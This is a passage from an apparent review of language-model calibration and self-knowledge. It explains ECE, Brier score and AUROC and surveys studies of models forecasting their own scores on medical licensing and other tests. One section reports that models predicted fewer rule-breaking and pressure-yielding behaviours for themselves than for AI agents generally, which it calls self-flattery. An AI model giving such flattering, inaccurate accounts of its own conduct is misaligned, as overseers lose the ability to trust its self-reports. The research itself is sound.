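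The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The score improves with calibration and with higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but it also depends heavily on accuracy. A model with accuracy *a* that attaches confidence *a* to every answer scores *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. A low Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the figure for that model's accuracy.

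Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half:

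AUROC = P(*R* > *W*) + ½ P(*R* = *W*)

*R* is the model's confidence in the right answer and *W* is its confidence in the wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them could ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

### Two models with 95 right answers

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 95 right. Model A reports 95% confidence in every answer. Model B reports 99% confidence in 90 answers, all of which are right, and 60% in the other ten, five of which are wrong.

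| Grade | Model A | Model B | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | +0.001 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.026 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so its ECE is zero. Model B is slightly underconfident on its 90 safe answers and overconfident on the other ten:

ECE = 0.9 × |1.00 − 0.99| + 0.1 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.019

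These two gaps almost cancel in the bias. Model B's squared differences add up to 90 × 0.01² + 5 × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6² = 2.609, so its Brier score, the average per question, is 0.026. For AUROC, each wrong answer ranks below 90 right ones and ties with five. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (90 + 2.5)/95 = 0.97.

Model A has the better ECE, even though its confidence ratings don't help identify its errors. A doctor who checked Model B's ten doubtful answers would find all five mistakes, while checking ten of Model A's answers would find half a mistake on average, the same as picking at random. Model B is clearly better for anyone who can check only some of the answers, and it has the better Brier score and AUROC.

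Model A's perfect ECE is also partly luck. If its true accuracy is 95%, its score on another 100 questions will differ from 95 by 1.7 on average, so its ECE will typically be about 0.017, almost the same as Model B's.

### Grading a model that is nearly always right

A model that always reports high confidence looks well calibrated when its accuracy is high. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly and reported 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore 0.064, the same as its error rate. A model that did the same on MedQA with 97% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.03, lower than that of many models whose confidence scores are meant to separate right answers from wrong ones. A newer model may therefore have a lower ECE than an older one only because it makes fewer mistakes.

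AUROC can detect a model that reports the same confidence for every answer, but calculating it requires wrong answers, and a strong model gives few. If one of Model B's five wrong answers had 99% confidence instead of 60%, its AUROC would drop from 0.97 to 0.87. Claude Fable 5 made two errors in OpenEvidence's test, and each would determine half of its AUROC. Darwin made no errors, so its AUROC would be undefined.

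Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in MedQA's answer key. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct answer is graded as confidently wrong, and near the top of the scale such questions could make up most of its recorded errors. Harder questions with a checked key would give more errors to study, though the result would then apply to harder questions.

Ties also limit AUROC, which makes it possible to check published figures. In Dai and Wang's experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and got 79% of those right, compared with 78% overall. On a single set of questions with those figures, AUROC could not exceed about 0.57, even if the model ordered all its other answers perfectly, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. Their figures are averages over three sets, which may explain some of the gap, but the results are hard to reconcile.

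### How the choice of bins changes ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, it equals the size of the bias, because overconfidence on some answers can offset underconfidence on others. With two bins split at 50% confidence, all of Model B's answers would fall in the upper bin, and its ECE would drop from 0.019 to 0.001.

ECE is usually computed with ten bins of equal width. Models state their confidence in round numbers, so many values fall exactly on a boundary between bins. Suppose a third model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 100% to another 50, of which 47 are right. If the program places 90% in the top bin, mean confidence and accuracy there are both 95%, and the ECE is zero. If it places 90% in the bin below, each bin has a gap of six points, and the ECE for the same answers is 0.06.

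*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that equal-width bins also put most items in the top bin when confidence is high, and that bins with equal numbers of items estimate the true calibration error with less bias. The best number of bins depends on the sample size.

But equal-count bins can give a misleading ECE when confidences are tied. If a program splits Model A's 100 identical confidences into ten bins of ten, the order of the questions determines which bins contain the five errors. The ECE is then between 0.05 and 0.09 instead of zero, and Model B scores better. A program should keep answers with tied confidences in the same bin, even if the bins end up unequal.

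The studies here use different bins to calculate ECE. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal counts, Dai and Wang used ten bins of equal width by default, and Bentegeac and colleagues used bins that adapt to the data. Small differences in ECE between papers are therefore not worth interpreting. The Brier score and AUROC don't require bins.

### How the methods compare

In older models, measuring agreement across repeated runs usually worked best. Xiong and colleagues found that on school mathematics, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while agreement over five runs reached 0.93. The gain on professional law questions was much smaller, from 0.52 to 0.66. On clinical questions, Testoni and Calixto cite a comparison by other researchers in which agreement beat both stated confidence and token probabilities, though it was still not well calibrated. Semantic entropy also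 did best overall in their own tests of ten open models.

Reasoning models have reversed the ranking of agreement and stated confidence. Del and colleagues tested three of them on eight science, health and economics subjects. Stated confidence from a single run had an average AUROC of 0.74. Agreement scored 0.67 with two runs and 0.76 with eight, but stated confidence averaged over the same number of runs scored higher in both cases. This may be because a reasoning model already tries and discards several solutions within a single run, so further runs add less.

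Del and colleagues averaged the agreement and the stated confidence with equal weight. This worked better than either measure alone and reached 0.80 with only two runs. The method takes little enough compute to be practical and needs no special access. The models were mid-sized, so the largest may behave differently.

### Training a model to predict whether it knows

All these methods use the model without further training. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a way to train a model to assess itself. They added an output to the model and trained it to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. To get the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and ten wrong, the question went into the data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know".

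The method needs access to a model's weights, and what the model learns transfers only partly to other tasks. After training on trivia, the largest model tested had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on completing passages from stories. Adding that task to the training raised the second figure to 0.85.

A more recent method trains the model to state its confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) builds on the finding that a simple formula, applied to a reasoning model's internal activity as it reaches an answer, gives a well-calibrated confidence even when the number the model states is much too high. Training Qwen3-14B, an open model, to state the formula's number cut its ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on factual questions like those in the training data. On other kinds of question, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113, which still leaves an average gap of 11 points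 between confidence and accuracy.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict its own success learns about itself or only learns which questions are hard for everyone. They used two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. When each model was trained on the other's record of right and wrong answers instead of its own, its predictions about itself became slightly worse. The models had therefore learned something about themselves, but the effect was small.

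## Whether a model can predict its total score

A model could predict its total score accurately from rough estimates of how hard the test is and how well similar models do. An accurate prediction is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears.

### GPT-4's forecasts on 100 questions

Dhakal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of GPT-4's performance in a USMLE-based case study*, tested GPT-4 on 100 multiple-choice questions, mostly from a USMLE question bank, with 16 from high-school biology textbooks. Before showing each question, they asked GPT-4 how confident it was "in answering the upcoming questions", on a scale from 0 to 1. They asked again after it answered. They did two runs of 100 questions and told GPT-4 whether each answer was right in only one of them.

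| Run | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.905 | 0.939 | 88 |
| Without feedback | 0.912 | 0.947 | 92 |

As forecasts of the total score, the first ratings were 2.5 points too high in one run and 0.8 points too low in the other. But a program that always gave a rating of 0.9 would have missed by two points each time. With 100 questions and accuracy near 90%, sampling error alone is about six points either way, so any forecast from the mid-80s to the mid-90s would have seemed accurate.

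The 16 biology questions make the result even harder to interpret. If GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, its accuracy on the other 84 questions was 86% with feedback and 90% without, and the forecast for the feedback run was nearly five points too high.

The ratings are also probably not forecasts of a score. The prompt labelled the ends of the scale "not confident" and "confident", and did not mention a share of questions answered correctly. Only the first rating in each run came before the whole test. By question 60 of the feedback run, GPT-4 had been told whether each of its 59 earlier answers was correct, and Dhakal and colleagues saw its confidence drop sharply after many of its mistakes.

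GPT-4's confidence rose by more than three points after it had seen and answered the questions. Averaged over both runs, its confidence went from about one point above its true score to about four points above. In the feedback run, the second rating may not be a self-assessment, because the paper's description suggests that GPT-4 learned whether its answer was right before giving that rating. The lowest second rating in that run was 0.76. If so, GPT-4 gave a confidence of at least 0.76 to twelve answers that the researchers had just marked wrong.

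The paper also suggests that feedback affected accuracy, but a gap of four questions is too small to support this. Even if both runs used the same questions and GPT-4 lost four right answers and gained none, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125.

The larger problem is that the study had no control in which GPT-4 predicted the score of AI systems in general. If GPT-4 had also answered 0.9 for them, its forecast would contain no information specific to GPT-4.

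### Forecasts on other kinds of test

A model that forecasts nearly the same score every time can look accurate on one test and very inaccurate on another. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with the free versions of chatbots available at the time on several tasks. In one study, ChatGPT-3.5 predicted the winners of each week's American football games and then estimated how many of its picks would be correct. Over nine weeks, it estimated 67.1% on average and got 66.4% right. Its weekly estimates were off by an average of 9.4 points, compared with 15.7 for the human participants.

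The weekly figures make this less remarkable. The standard deviation was only 2.2 points for ChatGPT's estimates, compared with 12.5 for its scores. With about 14 games a week, luck alone would make the scores vary that much. Estimating "about 67%" every week was therefore close to the best possible strategy, and ChatGPT could do that without any insight into its own picks.

Google's Gemini greatly overestimated its score on a drawing task, both before and after doing it. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university summary of the same research, Bittel reports that Gemini predicted it would identify 10.03 of 20 hand-drawn sketches on average, but it identified 0.93. Afterwards, it estimated that it had identified 14.40. People were also overconfident before the tasks, but they tended to lower their estimates afterwards.

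Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its total score on 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model for its probability of solving each task and had it attempt the tasks separately. The average of these probabilities gives the model's predicted score. They turned off reasoning in models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 so that these models could not solve a task before forecasting the result. Most models were still somewhat better than chance at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Overconfidence fell from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

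In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine tasks in a row, with a dollar gained for each success and a dollar lost for each failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. By the ninth task, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%, despite having seen its earlier failures. Some, including several Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more tasks and so made more money.

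Timing also matters. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), a paper on general-knowledge and science questions, proposes asking for confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt, and reports that this significantly reduced overconfidence. GPT-4's ratings and Gemini's estimates both rose after answering, so a forecast made beforehand may well be less likely to overstate the score.

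Overconfidence on hard tasks does not carry over directly to licensing questions, because high scores leave little room for it. A model that scores 97% can overestimate itself by three points at most. If a model always makes the same forecast, it can go from overconfident to underconfident as its scores rise, even if it knows no more or less about itself. For example, a forecast of 91%, GPT-4's average in Dhakal and colleagues' study, would have been too high for two earlier models on the official sample items. It would have been about 27 points too high for ChatGPT in December 2022, which got 64% of its Step 1 questions right, and about four points too high for GPT-4, which scored 86.7%. The same forecast would be almost nine points too low for Claude Fable 5, which scored 99.7% on OpenEvidence's set of MedQA questions.

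### Whether the forecast is about the model itself

A generic-subject control can test whether a model's predictions about itself draw on knowledge of that particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used this control across nine evaluations, most of them of behaviour such as giving in to pressure or breaking rules. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running each frontier model with and without reasoning. They measured how each model behaved, asked it to predict the results, and then asked it the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's answer about itself is no more accurate than its generic answer, there is no sign that it draws on such knowledge.

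One evaluation, called Capability, concerns right and wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on 20 questions per subject and kept 23 subjects for the final test. The correlations below show how well each kind of prediction matched the measured accuracies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation (*r*) |
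|---|---|
| Description of the subject; model asked about itself | 0.06 |
| Same description; model asked about AI agents in general | 0.10 |
| Model's own results on other subjects | 0.10 |
| Same results, read by a different model | 0.19 |
| The exact questions; model asked about itself | 0.43 |
| The exact questions; model asked about AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| The exact questions; average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.62 |
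| Average measured accuracy of the other models | 0.83 |

The model's predictions improved a lot when it was shown the exact questions, but hardly at all when it was asked about itself. The gap between 0.43 and 0.40 is far too small to count as evidence of self-knowledge. The 0.62 is an average over several models, which cancels out some of their individual errors, so it could beat a model's own prediction even if no other single model did.

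Blandfort and Pawar also gave each of the six smaller models the name of every model in the group, including its own, and asked it to predict each named model's accuracy by subject. On average, a model's predictions for its own name correlated with the results at 0.16, and its predictions for other names at 0.15. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3's strengths better than Llama 3.3 did.

When they repeated this with the exact questions on view, the correlations were 0.41 for the model's own name and 0.21 for other names. This gap may not show self-knowledge, because the model's predictions about others also matched its own results (0.28) better than those of the model they described (0.21). Reading a question probably sets off some of the same processing as answering it, whichever name is in the prompt, so the model's own difficulties affect every prediction it makes. The model does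 not seem to identify this as information about itself. In the final test, predictions from the exact questions matched the model's own results hardly better than other models' results (0.43 against 0.40).

#### What the correlation leaves out

These correlations measure only whether a model can tell its stronger subjects from its weaker ones, not whether it can predict its total score. Suppose a model scores 95%, 90% and 70% in three subjects of equal size, for a total of 85%.

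| Forecasts for the three subjects | Forecast total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, 70%, 50% | 65% | 1 |
| 85%, 85%, 85% | 85% | Undefined; Blandfort and Pawar count it as 0 |

The forecasts in the top row have a perfect correlation but give a total that is 20 points too low, while those in the bottom row give exactly the right total but have no correlation. So self-reports with a correlation of 0.06 could predict the total score well or badly.

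An appendix table of average errors bears more directly on whether a model can predict its total score. Because every subject has 20 questions, the average error over subjects equals the error in the total. Given only a description, models underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points on average, and their forecasts for AI agents in general were 15 points below their own actual scores. When they saw the exact questions, their forecasts were above their actual scores, by 7 points for themselves and 5 points for AI agents in general. These are averages over models, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

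Asking about the model itself raised the forecast by seven points in the first case and brought it closer to the truth. That could reflect self-knowledge, but self-flattery explains it at least as well. On six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Models seem to give themselves more favourable forecasts, and for accuracy the more favourable forecast happened to be closer to the truth. The forecasts were also not specific to each model. In a further comparison, models' forecasts of their own accuracy were 7 points too low on average, and other models' forecasts about themselves were 6 points too low when scored against the same results.

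#### Why there is so little to know

The 0.83 in the table comes from a method that never consults the model. It works because models find the same subjects hard. One can write a model's accuracy in a subject as

accuracy = model's general level + easiness of the subject + the model's own peculiarity in that subject

The general level is the same in every subject, so it drops out of the correlation. What remains is the easiness, which all models share, and the peculiarity. To estimate how much of the variation is peculiar to one model, Blandfort and Pawar compare the correlation with other models' results, *r*, to the ceiling *c*, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements:

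model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

For Capability, the share is about 0.04, which implies a ceiling of roughly 0.85 with *r* = 0.83. The ceiling is well below 1 because 20 questions give a rough measure of accuracy, with a standard error of eight percentage points for a model that gets 85% right.

Only 4% of the variation is left to explain, so even a model that knew its own peculiarities perfectly would hardly predict its score better than the average of other models does. The failure to find self-knowledge here is therefore weak evidence that models lack it. The evidence is stronger on the evaluations of rule-breaking by AI agents, where models differ much more from one another and the generic question did about as well overall. The self-report figure of 0.06 is still poor, because most of what the models needed to know was which subjects are hard for everyone, and they failed to report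 this from a description alone.

To predict its accuracy, a model has to predict its answer and judge whether that answer matches the answer key, which takes more than insight into its own behaviour. This also applies to medical licensing questions, and the answer key for MedQA is sometimes wrong.

Newer models did not do clearly better. The frontier models' self-reports were better than the smaller models' by 0.02 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17) across the four evaluations that suited both groups. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

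### Confidence that models share

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) approached the same issue by comparing models in pairs. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict yes or no whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, and then tested them. When one model said yes and another said no, they checked whether the first did better, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if confidence makes no difference. On factual questions from the SQuAD benchmark, tau averaged 0.037.

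Even that small effect disappeared among models with similar overall accuracy. Mathematics was an exception only because the reasoning models had worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated answers, gave a matching result on the factual questions. A single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. Models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Models that said yes often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, but across models, average confidence was only weakly related to average accuracy.

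The models' shared sense of difficulty was only partly right. On SQuAD, it correlated with actual difficulty at 0.59, but this fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting left out the questions on which nearly all the models agreed. They also tried to predict whether one model would answer correctly, either by asking that model 20 times or by averaging the single answers that all the models gave about themselves. The average across models did better in six of seven comparisons and tied in the other. Averaging gives the group an advantage here too, but a model with much private knowledge of its abilities should have been able to overcome it.

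These results don't contradict the small self-specific effect that Kadavath and colleagues found in models they had trained to predict their own success. Moran and Whiting tested models without that training and asked only for a yes or no, which discards any finer differences in confidence.

If each model has a habitual level of confidence, adding up its confidence in each answer will give a total that depends on the model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports average confidences from 62 to 88 out of 100 for six frontier models on a task about the ages of writers. Confidence was far better at indicating which model had answered than whether the answer was right.

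General questions about competence are no better at predicting performance. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models a psychological questionnaire on self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to cope. It has ten statements such as "I can usually think of something to do", and totals run from 10 to 40. The models answered consistently, with 95% of ratings identical across three attempts. But their totals ranged widely, even though all ten got every mathematics and common-sense question right. Grok 4 gave itself 31 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave itself 18, although Grok 4 wrote the weaker summaries. One Qwen model gave itself the minimum of 10 when it had done no tasks beforehand, and 30 after answering three mathematics questions. The study had only three tasks of each kind, so it can't rank the models' abilities, but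 it does show that consistent self-ratings can still be uninformative about performance.

### Forecasting from a name

A model can also forecast a score from what people have written about AI systems. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, measured how accurate such forecasts are. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts such as its developer and release date, and some sample questions from a benchmark, then asked it to estimate what share of the benchmark's questions the system would answer correctly. The prompt also included eight worked examples from other benchmarks to give Claude a sense of the scale.

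Across 400 combinations of a system and a benchmark, the estimated scores had a root-mean-square error of 13 points, compared with 25 for always guessing 50%. Across another 277 combinations, the error was 17 points, compared with 20 for always guessing 50%. The estimates were about as accurate as those from grading eight of the system's answers in the first set and four in the second. They are useful when no results are available, but running the system on a dozen questions will probably give a better estimate.

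Claude told strong systems from weak ones almost entirely by their names. When Shan and colleagues asked it which of two systems would score higher, it was right 81.7% of the time with only the names and the sample questions, and 82.0% with the full description. In a separate set of 71 cases, hiding the name, developer and release date raised the typical error from 14 points to 21, nearly as large as the error from guessing the same score every time. Some parts of a name hint at a system's strength, since "mini" suggests a weaker model and a higher version number a stronger one. A simple statistical model using such clues ordered 74.4% of the pairs correctly. Claude was about seven points more accurate, which suggests that it had also learned something about the systems themselves.

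The advantage shrinks for systems released after the forecaster's training cutoff. Shan and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with a simple rule, that the newer of two systems scores higher. For systems released before its June 2024 cutoff, GPT-4.1 ordered 21 percentage points more pairs correctly than the rule did. For later systems, it ordered 4 points fewer correctly. A different weighting of the same data gives leads of 14 points before the cutoff and 3 after, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's lead, measured on other data, fell from 16 points to 8. Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of this decline, because the statistical model also did worse on the newer systems. For *benchmarks* released after its cutoff, Claude's lead was only 2 points and could easily be zero.

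A forecaster may also judge the difficulty of a test without having seen any results for it. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from descriptions of benchmarks, with the names and results removed. The average error was 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 for results from 2025, after GPT-5's cutoff. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21 and 23 points, respectively. Recall of published results therefore can't explain all of GPT-5's accuracy. But predictions that are off by about 15 points are much too imprecise to be useful for a model that scores in the nineties on licensing questions.

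#### What this means for a new model asked about itself

Shan and colleagues asked about other systems, so what follows about a model's own score is an inference. A model's training data ends before anyone can test the finished model, so it cannot contain that model's published scores. The model is therefore in the same position as a forecaster asked about a system from after its cutoff. If it knows its own name, it can reason from its predecessors and the general trend, as an outsider could. A model with a later cutoff can do better, because its training data may include the results.

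An older model's score on licensing questions has become a much better forecast of a newer model's score as scores have neared 100%. The older Codex's 60.2% on MedQA would have been 21 points too low as a forecast for GPT-4. The 97% that OpenEvidence reported for GPT-5 in 2025 would have been less than 3 points too low for Claude Fable 5, which the company later measured at 99.7%. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough.

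### A test that could separate the explanations

None of these studies combines a current frontier model, licensing questions and a control. Dhakal and colleagues tested GPT-4 mostly on licensing questions, without a control. Blandfort and Pawar used a control and recent models, but they tested general-knowledge subjects and mainly scored how well the models ordered the subjects.

A good test of whether a model can predict its total score would need fresh questions, written after the training cutoff of every model involved and kept offline until the test. Several doctors should answer each question without seeing the answer key, so that errors in the key aren't mistaken for errors in the forecast. The questions should be divided into several tests, ranging from easy ones to ones that strong models often fail, so that a model that forecasts 95% on every test is easy to spot. Each test should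 be large enough to keep sampling error small.

Before each test, a researcher would open a new session with web search off, describe the test and ask the model what percentage it will get right. The control would use the same words but ask about a typical current AI model. Small changes in wording matter. When Blandfort and Pawar used "you" in describing situations to the model, changing only the subject of the final question altered the accuracy of its predictions. The difference vanished when they also removed "you" from the description. A second model would predict the first model's score, given the first model's name and the same description.

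The models should also differ in ability. Suppose model X scores 96% and model Y scores 84%. These invented forecasts show why testing X alone would not be enough:

| X's forecast for itself | Y's forecast for itself | Another model's forecasts for X and Y | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 92% and 92% | A figure that all models share |
| 97% | 97% | 92% and 92% | The shared figure plus flattery |
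| 95% | 85% | 95% and 85% | Public information about X and Y |
| 95% | 85% | 92% and 92% | Something X and Y know about themselves |

In the second row, X's forecast is only one point off its score, but Y's forecast is 13 points too high, so X's accuracy doesn't show that it can judge its own ability. A developer could rule out public information more firmly by running the test on a model before announcing it, when nobody has written about it.

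After the test, the researcher would ask for the total again, in a session that contains all the questions and the model's answers. As a control, a second model would read the same session and estimate the same total. If the second model did just as well, the information was in the answers and available to any reader. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar with past results. Across their evaluations, models' predictions from their own records correlated with the models' actual behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28.

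## Whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones

An accurate forecast of a model's total score does not show which of its answers are wrong. On medical questions, models released up to 2024 often stated confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, although the probabilities they assigned to the same answers did much better. Newer models look better calibrated, but much of the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes.

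### Stated confidence in older models

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested twelve models on 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties. They had GPT-4 rephrase each question twice, for a total of 1,965, and asked the models to divide 100% confidence among four options. GPT-4o's average confidence was 64.4% in its right answers and 59.0% in its wrong ones. The paper reports gaps of 0.6 to 5.4 points across the twelve models, but its table shows a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B and higher confidence in wrong answers for four of the weaker models.

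A gap in points is hard to interpret, because it depends on how widely a model's confidences are spread. If the confidences in right and wrong answers roughly follow normal distributions, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the gap can be converted to an AUROC:

AUROC ≈ Φ( (μ_right − μ_wrong) / √(σ_right² + σ_wrong²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-4o, the value in brackets is 5.39/√(16.11² + 14.31²), or 0.25, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was only 3.2 points, but its confidences varied less, so its AUROC is almost the same, at 0.59.

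In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) measured AUROC directly and got 0.60 for both of these models. They gave 48 models the text of 300 questions from a 2022 self-assessment for gastroenterologists and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest AUROC, 0.63, and several small models were below 0.5.

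GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got about 74% of the questions right in both studies, but their average confidence was very different. GPT-4o averaged 63% when it had to divide its confidence among the options and 89% when it rated its answer out of ten. This made it underconfident in one study and overconfident in the other, though its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed. The studies also used different questions, but the 26-point gap is more likely due to how they asked for confidence.

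Naderi and colleagues also checked whether confidence fell on questions that people found hard. In the six models they tested this way, accuracy fell as the questions got harder, but confidence stayed about the same. Between 13% and 65% of human test-takers got each question in the hardest quarter right, compared with 89% to 99% in the easiest quarter, according to the supplement to a later version of their paper, *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*.

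In another test, GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones even less well. *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance* reports that the model got 88 of 120 questions right on the Polish vascular surgery exam, with no strong link between correctness and confidence on a five-point scale. Dividing the paper's rank statistic, U = 1336, by the number of pairs of right and wrong answers (88 × 32) gives an AUROC of 0.47, or 0.53 if the comparison ran in the other direction, both close to chance.

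### The probability behind the letter

In 2023, Nori and colleagues grouped answers to official USMLE practice questions by the probability the model had assigned to its chosen letter. Where GPT-4's probability averaged 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, about the same as its overall score on those questions. They suggested that calibration may improve with scale, but they compared only two models and did not measure how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

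Bentegeac and colleagues tested models on 2,522 MedQA questions with the temperature at zero. For every model, the probability of the answer letter separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, by a wide margin.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
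| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so it made about 277 errors. Suppose a doctor checks every answer whose confidence falls below the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones. With stated confidence, the doctor would check about 38% of the answers and catch 74% of the errors. With letter probability, the doctor would check 28% of the answers and catch 87% of the errors. Both results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same questions.

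Part of the reason is that stated confidences are often identical. GPT-3.5's median stated confidence was 100, and even at its best cut-off, 91% of its wrong answers counted as confident. Letter probabilities were also very high, but small differences between them helped separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's best cut-off for letter probability rounds to 100%, so an answer with a probability slightly below 100% was more likely to be wrong.

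Bentegeac and colleagues also looked at the probabilities of the other letters. A model usually put nearly all the probability on one option when it was right, and often spread it over several when it was wrong. They suggest that a model with less knowledge of a question divides its probability among the possible answers. A model has to generate a stated confidence as additional text, and they think the number may partly imitate how people exaggerate, as in "100% sure".

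Entropy, which uses the probabilities of all the answer letters, separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the probability of the chosen letter alone. Perplexity, which covers every token in the reply, did worse. For Llama 3.1-70b, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the chosen letter's probability. Most of the reply was a fixed template, so including those tokens probably diluted the information from the letter.

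Changing the prompt made little difference. Telling the model that it was a medical expert had no clear effect on letter probability, and adding three solved examples raised its AUROC by only 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1-8b. Language mattered more for small models. On exam questions from mainland China, Phi-3-Mini's AUROC fell to 0.56.

Even GPT-4o's letter probabilities were not very good estimates of how likely an answer was to be right. Their Brier score was 0.09, only slightly better than the 0.098 that a constant confidence of 89% would have scored. They were much more useful for deciding which answers to check first.

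### Confidence before the answer

In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) gave 150 questions from a review book for the US psychiatry board exam to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Before each model answered a question, they asked it how likely it was to produce an accurate and relevant response. The ratings had no detectable correlation with correctness for GPT-4 (*r* = −0.004) or GPT-4o (*r* = −0.08). For GPT-3.5, the table shows a weak positive correlation of 0.21, although the abstract describes it as inverse.

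GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly overall, but it gave a confidence below 20 to about 65% of the questions it then got right and 63% of those it got wrong. These low ratings suggest that it did not use the scale as the researchers intended.

Repeating the questions was much more useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Each model answered every question ten times. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 90% of the questions it had got right at the first attempt, but on only 25% of those it had got wrong. About 119 questions therefore had unanimous answers, 95% of them right, while more than half of the first answers to the other 31 or so were wrong. Later prompts listed the model's earlier answers, which could have made it repeat itself or encouraged it to reconsider, so the result may not carry over to independent runs.

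### Models from 2025

In their June 2026 paper, Boie and colleagues tested six models on 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. The last column of the table, calculated from the models' accuracies, shows the ECE each model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE at a constant 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
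| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
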